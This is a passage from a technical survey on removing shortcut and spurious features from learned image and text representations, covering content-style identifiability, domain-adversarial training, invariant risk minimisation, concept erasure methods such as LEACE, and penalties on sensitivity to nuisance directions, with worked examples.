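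Real images may have structure that favours the right axes, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets. Method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without factor labels. Settings that worked best on one dataset and measure matched or beat randomly chosen ones only 55% of the time on a different dataset and measure.

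The class labels that Chroma-VAE uses cannot show which feature is the core one either. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) leave that decision to a person. They train a β-VAE and rank its axes by how strongly each is related to the label, then vary one high-ranking axis at a time and decode the results so that a person can see what it controls. In each of six datasets, the person could find the shortcut by looking at no more than the top three axes. One shortcut found this way was that close-ups in a collection of lemon photographs tended to show bad lemons.

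Detecting a shortcut this way is easier than removing it. In a set of COVID-19 X-rays, one axis changed the patient's position and could also change how the lungs looked. A person can still recognise the shortcut in such an axis, but deleting the axis would also remove information about the disease.

### Pairs of images that share their content

Pairs of images can supply the missing information. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the factors that stay the same within a pair "content" and those that may change "style". A pair might show one bird on two backgrounds. Let x and x̃ be the two images, and train an encoder g to minimise

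E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is the entropy, which measures how widely the representations spread out. The first term is zero only if g ignores everything that changes within pairs. An encoder could achieve that by giving every image the same vector, but the entropy term penalises this and rewards keeping all the information that remains. They proved that with unlimited data, the best g contains all the information about the content and none of the style except what the content itself reveals. In technical terms, it identifies the content block up to an invertible function.

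The theorem holds even when content and style are dependent, as bird and background are. In simulations where style depended on content, the learned representation predicted content almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but it also predicted style fairly well (R² = 0.80). The representation thus changed little when only the style of a given image changed, but it was still statistically dependent on style.

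The theorem has demanding conditions. Every style factor must change in some of the pairs, so a shortcut that never changes counts as content. Every combination of content and style must have some chance of occurring, a condition that fails if the original photographs never show a waterbird on land. One must also know the number of content factors.

Ordinary image augmentation is a poor substitute for true pairs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object and paired different small crops of each image. The resulting representation captured the background colour perfectly and the kind of object no better than chance. When they also distorted the colours, it captured the kind of object perfectly but lost the background colour. When they instead changed the objects' positions directly in the rendering program, the representation captured both.

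Some newer results relax some of these requirements. *SplitJEPA* (2026) drops the decoder and trains by prediction in the latent space, so a poor image model like the one for the X-rays would matter less, but it still needs samples known to share the invariant part. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) points out that grouping views of the same thing is not enough to separate the individual factors within the content block. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) identifies whole blocks from structural constraints instead of pairs, so it depends on those constraints holding.

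### Labels for where the data came from

Recording which collection an image belongs to is often easier than finding pairs. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved that these domain labels can be enough to identify the content if the content has the same distribution in every domain and the styles differ enough. To identify the style block as well, they assume that small changes in content and small changes in style move the image in perpendicular directions. One normally has to fix the block sizes in advance, but according to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), Shrestha and Fu showed that a sparsity constraint on the representation makes this unnecessary.

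The condition on content rules out the obvious way to assign domain labels to the bird photographs, which is to put those with water in one domain and those with land in the other. Waterbirds would be common in the first domain and rare in the second, so the distribution of content would differ between them. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) avoids this problem by also using class labels, and requires only that the content has the same distribution across environments within each class. But if the nuisance block has n dimensions, the proof needs n + 1 sufficiently different environments, so a background that takes up 50 latent dimensions would need 51 environments.

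Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model with normally distributed data and uses γ to measure how much the spurious features shift between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the core directions. In the regime the paper analyses in most detail, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. The paper also constructs cases where an exhaustive search would find the core direction from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm could. That result depends on an unproved hardness assumption and concerns the worst case, so it does not show that image datasets are this difficult.

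### Splitting with labels for the nuisance factor

The most informative supervision is a label for the nuisance factor itself. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tests partitioning with such labels. The encoder produces a core block and a nuisance block, each with two axes. One linear head predicts the disease from the core block, another predicts the nuisance factor from the nuisance block, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the blocks.

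The network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance factor, and deposits called drusen in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the nuisance factor. The disease and nuisance labels agreed in 95% of the training images and conflicted in 95% of the test images. The scores below are AUROC, the probability (in percent) that the network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. "Leak" is the accuracy with which a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the nuisance factor from the core block, where 50% is chance.

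| Method | X-rays: AUROC | X-rays: leak | Eye scans: AUROC | Eye scans: leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46 | 85 | 74 | 84 |
| Rebalancing only | 84 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 76 | 88 | 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 85 | 54 | 98 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 85 | 52 | 97 | 53 |

The penalty can measure dependence with distance correlation or mutual information. Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of labels until all combinations are equally common. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as the best splits, although its core block contained more information about the patient's sex. On the eye scans, the best splits added seven or eight points.

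Distance correlation helped little on the X-rays without rebalancing, probably because independence conflicts with accuracy when the label and the nuisance factor are correlated. Rebalancing removes that correlation. But the conflict cannot be the whole explanation, since the mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing. Training with that penalty took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

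The leak figures come from nearest neighbours, so they could miss a nuisance factor that training had only scaled down. The disease heads were linear and could have undone that scaling, but they still scored high on the reversed test set, which suggests that they did not rely on any nuisance information that remained. With the right labels, then, a split can work without a nearest-neighbour classifier. Müller and Berens had a label for the one nuisance factor that mattered and some training examples that conflicted with the shortcut, neither of which Chroma-VAE needs.

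## Removing nuisance information from a learned representation

Partitioning works only if the encoder confines background information to axes that encode nothing else. Other methods try to remove this information from the whole representation, since it may be spread over all the axes. They do so either by changing how the encoder learns or by editing the vectors that a trained encoder produces.

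### Training the encoder against a background classifier

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds a second head to the network. The usual head predicts the label from the representation z, and the second head, the discriminator, uses z to predict which domain the image came from. A domain might be a hospital or, for the bird photographs, a type of background. As the discriminator learns to predict the domain, the encoder learns to produce a z that makes this difficult.

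Let L_y be the loss on the label, L_d the discriminator's loss and μ the step size. Each training step changes the encoder's parameters θ by

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ).

The minus sign in front of λ makes the encoder increase the loss that the discriminator is reducing, whereas a plus sign would make this ordinary training on two tasks. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator implements the minus sign. It passes z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. If the gradient from the discriminator is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the encoder receives −0.1.

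A representation can still contain nuisance information when the discriminator performs no better than chance, because a different classifier may be able to find it. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that newly trained classifiers could recover attributes that adversarial training was meant to remove from text representations.

Even perfect removal causes a second problem, for the same reason as the 60% cap on the bird classifier. If the representation has the same distribution in two hospitals, a classifier that uses it must have error rates that add up to at least the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates. If 50% of patients have pneumonia at the training hospital and 10% at the new one, a classifier that makes no errors at the first must misclassify at least 40% of patients at the second.

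Zhao and colleagues proved a version for imperfect removal in 2019:

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½(d(Y₁, Y₂) − d(Z₁, Z₂))²,

which holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' distributions of labels or representations. Making the representations more alike reduces d(Z₁, Z₂) and so raises the minimum error.

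Matching the domains only among images with the same label avoids this conflict, but it can still favor a feature that fails in new domains. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = core + offset and x₂ = offset, where the offset depends on the domain and the label is positive when the core feature is above zero. In the two training domains, the core feature's distribution shifts in the opposite direction to the offset, so x₁ has the same distribution in both domains within each class. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is perfect in training but scores 62.5% in a new domain. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals the core feature, so it works in every domain, but it fails the matching condition.

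They also tested networks on synthetic data with a simple spurious feature and a more complex core feature. Test accuracy was 57.6% for ERM, 53.0% for domain-adversarial training and 55.9% for its class-conditional version. Matching examples with the same core feature value gave 77.8%, but this requires knowing that value.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. It requires the same head to be the best one in each of them. The objective is

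min over h and c of Σₑ Rₑ(c∘h), subject to c minimising Rₑ(·∘h) for every e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in training environment e. In the original ColorMNIST, with 80% and 90% agreement between colour and label, a representation of colour fails the condition because the best head gives colour more weight in the second environment. The digit is 75% reliable in both, so it passes.

Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best head for each environment at every step of training. The 2019 paper therefore proposed a practical penalty called IRMv1, which Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) analyse in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. The network h now outputs the score directly, and training minimises

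Σₑ [Rₑ(h) + λ(dRₑ(w·h)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if making every score slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Coding label, colour and digit class as ±1 and using squared loss shows how strong the penalty has to be. The best colour-only score is 0.6 times the colour in the first environment and 0.8 times the colour in the second. Using 0.7 times the colour in both gives derivatives of 0.14 and −0.14, which add a penalty of 0.039λ. The losses for this score sum to 1.02, compared with 1.5 for the best digit-only score, which has no penalty. The digit-only score therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 12. If colour matched the label 89% of the time in one environment and 91% in the other, λ would have to be above about 380.

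Yoshida and Slavakis prove more generally that if the losses sum to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the derivative changes with w. A network that fits the training data closely therefore has a small penalty whichever features it uses. This is a particular problem for large networks, which can fit almost any training set.

The penalty can even be exactly zero for a function that uses the background, as Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 with problems that have only two binary features. For example, suppose a bird feature matches the label 90% of the time, and a background feature matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in another. Let the score have the sign of the bird feature, with size 0.96 when the two features agree and 0.29 when they disagree. Up to rounding, this function has zero penalty in every environment,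 including ones outside the training set. Its training losses are 0.30 and 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the best score that uses only the bird, so it also has a lower IRMv1 objective. But its loss rises to 0.76 if the background matches the label only 10% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that the full objective can fail too. In their linear model, IRM needs more training environments than there are spurious dimensions. With nonlinear encoders, a solution can look nearly invariant on the training environments and still behave like ERM on data that differ enough from them. Yoshida and Slavakis report improvements from penalising artificial mixtures of environments, but also note that IRM methods have often failed to beat well-tuned ERM.

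### From repeated projection to LEACE

A third approach, concept erasure, leaves the encoder unchanged and edits its output so that a specified class of predictors can no longer predict a given attribute from it. Researchers have used the method mainly to remove gender or race from text representations, but also to remove artefacts from image classifiers.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a linear probe to predict the attribute. It then projects the representations onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that don't affect the probe's output. A new probe may still be able to predict the attribute from other directions, so the two steps repeat until linear probes fail to predict it.

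Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can take many rounds and remove a large part of the representation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to erase part-of-speech information from the representations of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions in a single step.

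LEACE guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when every attribute group has the same mean representation, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so with a convex loss, replacing each vector in the group with that mean cannot increase the average loss. If all groups have the same mean, the predictor then gives the same output for every vector, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant prediction. If the means differ, a linear predictor can use the difference.

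Many projections make the means equal. LEACE uses the one that moves the representations least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

W transforms the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses W. For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE removes one direction.

On BERT encodings of short biographies, LEACE reduced a gender probe's accuracy to chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap between the classifier's hit rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the measure rose to 0.158. This can happen because LEACE equalises the average scores of men and women overall, but not within each profession.

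### What linear erasure leaves behind

Nonlinear predictors can still recover nuisance information when the group means are equal. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every photograph on land, and −1 or +1 equally often for those on water. Both groups have mean 0, so a linear predictor of the background gains nothing from the coordinate. But its square is 0 on land and 1 on water, which identifies the background perfectly.

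In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase one attribute of each of 85 pairs of CelebA attributes from the representations of four image encoders. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear probes for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 50, as the theorem requires. On new images, the averages for the four encoders were between 54 and 55, because estimates from a finite sample are not exact. A small neural network reached between 86 and 90, so most of the information was still there in a form that linear predictors could not use.

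### Erasing the background also removes part of the bird

Linear erasure can also remove too much. Suppose z₁ is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while z₂ is exactly +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. The two types of bird are equally common, and bird and background match in 90% of photographs. The sign of z₁ alone classifies 97.7% of the birds correctly.

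Deleting z₂ is not enough for linear guardedness, since z₁ still helps predict the background by revealing the species. The covariance with the background is 0.8 for z₁ and 1 for z₂, so LEACE has to remove the direction (0.8, 1). What remains is the quantity z₁ − 0.8z₂, with these averages:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Landbird | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average over all photographs with water is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and it is also 0 for land, so the erasure has succeeded. However, a waterbird on water is now only 0.2 above the threshold, compared with 1 before, and the noise is unchanged, so accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds falls from 97.7% to 65.5%. The erasure also fails to hide the background from someone who knows the species, since waterbirds have much higher values on land than on water.

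INLP and adversarial training have a related problem, because both rely on a classifier to locate the attribute. If z₂ had as much noise as z₁, a least-squares probe for the background would give the bill about a third as much weight as the water, so projecting out the probe's direction would also remove some of the bill. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied a setting designed to favour the probe, in which the attribute's own features were enough to predict it perfectly. The trained probe still used other features. They proved that even in this setting both kinds of method can fail to remove the attribute correctly, and in the worst case can destroy all the features useful for the main task. Their experiments on synthetic data, sentence pairs and tweets supported this.

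### Attempts to keep the label's signal

Holstege and colleagues proposed joint subspace estimation in 2024. The method jointly estimates one set of directions for the spurious feature and another for the label, and requires the two sets to be orthogonal. This makes it less likely to remove label information that is correlated with the spurious feature. In tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and sentence pairs, it separated the spurious feature from the label better than earlier removal methods. However, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that it gives up linear guardedness.

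The paper's own method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), keeps the guarantee. It projects the representations so that their covariance with the attribute becomes zero and their covariance with the label stays unchanged. Among all projections that do both, it changes the representations least.

But Holstege and colleagues also proved that choosing SPLINCE over LEACE makes no difference if one then retrains a linear head without regularisation. Both methods remove the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left, which a retrained head can undo. In the bird example, SPLINCE multiplies z₁ − 0.8z₂ by a constant and copies it into both coordinates, so accuracy on matching birds is still 65.5%.

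The arrangement matters when the head is frozen or regularised. With a regularised head, SPLINCE had better worst-group accuracy than LEACE on biographies and toxic comments when the label and attribute were strongly correlated. In the language model Llama 2 7B, both methods greatly reduced the influence of gender stereotypes on whether the model continued with "he" or "she". LEACE also weakened the influence of words that do indicate gender, such as "waitress", while SPLINCE strengthened it by about half, even though SPLINCE had preserved the covariance as intended.

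He and colleagues argue that the problem is trying to make the representation uninformative about the attribute overall. Even a score that depends only on the species has a higher average on water backgrounds, which is also why the perfect classifier fails the unconditional independence test. If the label is correlated with the attribute, a representation that keeps any linear signal about the label therefore cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label.

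Their alternative, TC-LEACE, requires guardedness only among examples with the same label. In the bird example, only z₂ varies with the background within a species, so TC-LEACE removes the direction (0, 1) and keeps all of z₁.

The test used 19,237 chest X-rays from one hospital. The label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition and which classifiers are known to use as a shortcut. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. All scores are AUROC.

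| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 91 | 73 | 87 |
| Same, comparing only images without a tube | 89 | 81 | 85 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, strongest predictor | 87 | 77 | 77 |

The second row is the most useful for judging shortcuts, because the model cannot rely on a tube there. LEACE lost eight points and TC-LEACE three, so LEACE had removed more of the signal from the lung itself. After LEACE, the linear head also detected treated collapsed lungs less reliably than untreated ones, just as the waterbirds on water became the hard cases in the example. A neural network could recover most of the diagnosis, but it could also still recognise the tube.

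On the CelebA pairs, TC-LEACE helped only where the two attributes were strongly correlated. Most pairs were not, and the average improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also needs labels for both attributes and enough examples of each combination. The X-rays included only about 170 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung, and the hardest version of Waterbirds would have no waterbirds on land.

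### Nonlinear erasure

According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), keeping nonlinear classifiers from recovering nuisance information was still a largely open problem. Since then, two methods have brought such classifiers close to chance on standard text benchmarks.

The first is Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026). It trains a series of encoders, each of which further reduces the representation's statistical dependence on the attribute. It measures dependence with HSIC, which compares the two through a rich set of nonlinear functions and is zero only if they are independent. The best earlier methods left gender or race predictable from fine-tuned BERT representations at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, and Obliviator reduced this to chance. It preserved more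 accuracy on the main task when applied to representations from a stronger language model, DeepSeek, which suggests that part of the accuracy loss depends on how the model mixes the attribute with task information.

Performance also fell further when Akbari and colleagues made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in the data. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence, but the conflict in the bird example would have the same effect.

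The second method, from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), uses an encoder to compress the original representation X into a vector Z, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the true value of the attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, Z does not need to store it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between Z and the attribute. The attribute label thus plays the role of the nuisance block in a partitioned representation.

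On BERT representations of biographies, this method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept 74% accuracy on profession without using profession labels. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept 61% accuracy on profession when it could use those labels and 56% when it could not.

Simai and colleagues also proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the attribute, then Z contains everything except the attribute. Training is not guaranteed to meet either condition. More importantly for shortcuts, the proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. Small violations of this assumption did only a little damage in simulations, but the 90% correlation between water and waterbirds is a large violation.

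Editing a representation can also make the nuisance attribute easier to predict. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* uses each example's true attribute value to make a smaller edit, but according to its documentation, this can increase the information available to nonlinear predictors. He and colleagues observed such an increase after subtracting an attribute-dependent vector from medical image representations. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the chest tube rose by 7 to 14 points. *MANCE* (2026) is designed to limit damage to other information by allowing only edits that keep representations close to those the network naturally produces.

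### The limit on perfect erasure

No method can avoid a certain loss if it removes the attribute completely. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if Z is computed from X alone and carries no information about the attribute A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

Here I(Z; X) is the information Z keeps about the original representation X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known. If A is a balanced yes-or-no attribute that X fully determines, Z loses at least one bit of information about X. The proof assumes a finite set of possible representations, and the bound cannot be reached for some datasets.

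One bit is little for a representation with hundreds of coordinates, but it may be information needed to predict the label. The same argument applied to the label Y shows that if Z is independent of A, then I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | A). Suppose two bird species are equally common and bird and background match in 90% of photographs. A representation that is independent of the background can then keep at most 0.47 of the one bit that identifies the species. At 95%, the match rate in Waterbirds, the maximum is 0.29. A better erasure method cannot raise these limits, but they no longer apply if independence is required only within each species.

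## Penalising sensitivity to a known nuisance direction

Function-level invariance avoids these limits on erasure, because the representation can keep the background as long as the output does not respond to it. If we know the direction along which the background varies, we can penalise the output's sensitivity to that direction during training. (One can estimate the direction from labelled examples or, as Pal and colleagues do, guess it from its correlation with the label.)

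### Tangent propagation

The method began in handwriting recognition, where a 3 remains a 3 if we rotate it slightly. In 1991, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, proposed training a network to have a zero derivative along such transformations. Let s(α, x) be the image x rotated by an angle α. The tangent vector is

t = ∂s(α, x)/∂α at α = 0,

which lists how fast each pixel changes as the rotation begins. To compute it, one rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides by the angle. The output then changes at the rate J_f(x)t, where J_f is the Jacobian of the whole network, and training minimises

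classification loss + λ Σ ‖J_f(x)t‖²,

with the sum running over the training images. One pass through a linearised copy of the network gives J_f(x)t, so there is no need to compute the full Jacobian. Several transformations can each have their own tangent vector. If the derivative is zero along two of them, it is also zero along every combination, so a network that ignores small horizontal and vertical shifts also ignores small diagonal ones.

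An alternative is to add rotated copies of the images to the training set. Simard and colleagues compared this with tangent propagation on a small problem, in which a network had to learn a function with three flat stretches. Tangent propagation needed 1,300 passes through the training set, compared with 8,000 for training with the extra copies. Each pass with the copies also took longer, so that method required about ten times as much computation overall. Slightly distorted copies are so similar to the originals that each one adds little information.

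For the bird photographs, we could take two images, x and x′, of one bird on different backgrounds and blend them using s(α, x) = (1 − α)x + αx′. The tangent vector is then x′ − x.

### Why input noise acts as a penalty on the Jacobian

Adding random noise to the inputs during training has nearly the same effect as a sensitivity penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved this for small noise of equal strength in every direction. The same derivation works for noise with any covariance matrix Σ.

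Let the network have a single output f(x), let y be the target, and let ξ be noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. For small noise,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀξ + ½ξᵀHξ,

where g is the gradient of f (its Jacobian, written as a column) and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Write r = f(x) − y for the error without noise. The squared loss on the noisy input, up to second order in ξ, is

½(f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ ½r² + r·gᵀξ + ½(gᵀξ)² + ½r·ξᵀHξ.

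Now average over the noise. The term r·gᵀξ disappears because the noise has mean zero. The average of (gᵀξ)² is gᵀΣg, and the average of ξᵀHξ is tr(HΣ), the sum of the diagonal entries of HΣ. This leaves

½r² + ½gᵀΣg + ½r·tr(HΣ).

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on the Jacobian, weighted by Σ. The third is the curvature term, which depends on how the slope of f changes. It can be negative, so it would make a poor penalty by itself.

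Bishop shows that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum. The function that minimises the squared loss predicts the average target for each input, so its errors r average to zero at each input. Small noise of variance σ² changes this function only by an amount of order σ². The curvature term already contains a factor of σ², so at the minimum it is of order σ⁴. The argument requires a flexible network and plenty of data. (Bishop's printed formula has half the coefficient on the curvature term, but this doesn't affect the result.) For a linear network, H is zero and the result is exact for noise of any size.

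Σ determines which sensitivities the noise penalises. Noise of variance σ² along a single unit direction d gives the penalty ½σ²(gᵀd)², which is tangent propagation with d as the tangent vector. Equal noise in all directions gives ½σ²‖g‖², which is uniform Jacobian regularisation. For the duck classifier's head 2z₁ + 3z₂, where z₁ encodes the bill and z₂ the water, noise with σ² = 0.1 on the water coordinate alone adds a penalty of 0.45. The same noise on both coordinates adds 0.65, of which 0.2 comes from the bill.

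Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Bishop's result for that case implies that noise penalises the squared slope of the log-odds with a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Small noise therefore penalises sensitivity only weakly when the network is already confident, even if that confidence comes from a shortcut.

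### Penalising annotated pixels

Sometimes nobody can write down the transformation, but a person can mark the part of the image that should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use such annotations. They set A_nd to 1 if pixel d in image n is irrelevant and to 0 otherwise, and add to the usual loss

λ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)²,

where pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for image n, and the outer sum runs over images and pixels. Marking every pixel as irrelevant turns this into a uniform penalty, similar to one that Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992.

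With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log-odds. The penalty is therefore strongest on confident predictions and is zero at p = 0.5, whereas the noise penalty on the log-odds is strongest at p = 0.5. The two penalties can act on different training images even when they apply to the same pixels.

Ross and colleagues tested their method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Without the penalty, a network was 99.6% accurate on the training set and 55% accurate on the test set. Penalising the gradient in the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

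The method works even when only some images are annotated. In another experiment, a network could classify small coloured images by either of two rules, one based on the corners and one on the top row. With ordinary training, it always learned the corner rule. Penalising its sensitivity to the corners made it switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images.

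One cannot choose λ by validation accuracy, because the validation images normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the penalty and the classification loss similar in size at the start of training. A λ ten times larger or smaller worked about as well, but with a much larger λ, the penalty outweighed the classification loss and the network guessed at random.

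### Penalising finite changes

Gradient penalties control the slope only at the training images. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, illustrate this with points in a plane where the vertical coordinate is irrelevant, so the ideal boundary between the classes is a vertical line. When they trained a network with a gradient penalty, its boundary was nearly vertical beside every training point but curved in between, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network, straightened the boundary. But weight decay also smooths the network's response to relevant features, which can reduce accuracy.

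A consistency loss compares the outputs for two versions of an image directly:

E(f(x) − f(x̃))²,

where x̃ is the image x with a different background. Recall the head that adds 3 to the score when the water coordinate passes 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. A gradient penalty at the duck on the lawn and the duck on the pond is zero, but the consistency loss for this pair is 9. For a small step along a tangent vector, the consistency loss reduces to the tangent penalty multiplied by the squared step size.

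Heo and colleagues use a closely related loss. They alter the annotated pixels and train the network to give the altered image its original label. The alteration can be random noise, or the most harmful change that a gradient search can find within a set range. A third method calculates bounds on the output that hold for every change in the range. On the points in the plane, this method produced an almost vertical decision boundary without weight decay. However, Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers.

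Random alterations work less well when there are many spurious features. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with one core feature and D spurious features. Each spurious feature equals the label exactly, while the core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with independent random noise on the spurious features gives the core feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one spurious feature, 0.5 for ten and 0.01 for 990.

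This happens because independent noise averages out. If each of 990 copies of a signal has independent noise of variance 1, the noise in their mean has variance 1/990, so the mean is a better predictor than the core feature. Many pixels of a lake can reveal the water in the same way, however noisy each one is. The problem disappears if the noise moves all the copies together, because averaging then doesn't reduce it. The core weight is then K/(K + 1), or 0.91, for any number of copies. A shortcut with many dimensions is therefore not a problem in itself if we know the direction in which its parts move together.

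Combining altered images with a gradient penalty worked best in Heo and colleagues' experiments, reducing the error rate by 20–90% relative to the best earlier method. One can also build an invariance into the network, for example with a projection. Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, note that penalties and altered training data can perform comparably in practice when the invariance is a known symmetry.

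### The right axis, the wrong axis and every axis

A linear model shows how much the choice of direction matters. Suppose ordinary training would give the weights w₀ = (0.6, 0.8), the first for the core feature and the second for the spurious one. Now add a penalty whose matrix Σ′ sets how strongly it acts on each direction:

½‖w − w₀‖² + λwᵀΣ′w.

Setting the derivative to zero gives w − w₀ + 2λΣ′w = 0, and hence

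w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹w₀.

Let λ = 2, and let the diagonal entries of Σ′ sum to 1 for every penalty. Putting the whole total on one axis divides the weight on that axis by 1 + 2·2·1 = 5. Splitting it evenly divides both weights by 1 + 2·2·½ = 3. The last column shows the score of a shortcut-conflicting example with a core feature of +1 and a spurious feature of −1. The correct score for this example is positive.

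| Penalty | Core weight | Spurious weight | Score of conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Spurious axis only | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Both axes evenly | 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Core axis only | 0.12 | 0.8 | −0.68 |

Only the penalty on the spurious axis corrects the mistake. It doesn't have to be strong, since any λ above 1/6 reduces the spurious weight below 0.6. The even penalty leaves the ratio of the weights at 4 to 3 and shrinks every score to a third, so a linear classifier with its threshold at zero makes the same decisions as before.

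The even penalty can do worse than this when the features are correlated, a case the simple formula doesn't cover. Suppose the bird coordinate always equals the label, coded as ±1, and the background coordinate matches it 90% of the time. Least-squares training without a penalty gives the weights (1, 0), so the model doesn't use the background. Adding ½‖w‖² to the loss ½E(w·z − y)² changes the weights to about (0.40, 0.24). Spreading weight across two correlated features keeps the sum of squared weights small, so the even penalty makes the model rely on the background. Penalising only the background weight would leave (1, 0) unchanged.

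### What happens if the penalty misses a direction

The background may vary along several directions, and the designer of the penalty may know only some of them. Rajput proved in May 2026 that in the linear model above, increasing λ removes all sensitivity to the nuisance, whatever the initial weights, if and only if Σ′ penalises every direction along which the nuisance varies. If Σ′ misses one, some sensitivity remains for some initial weights, however large λ is.

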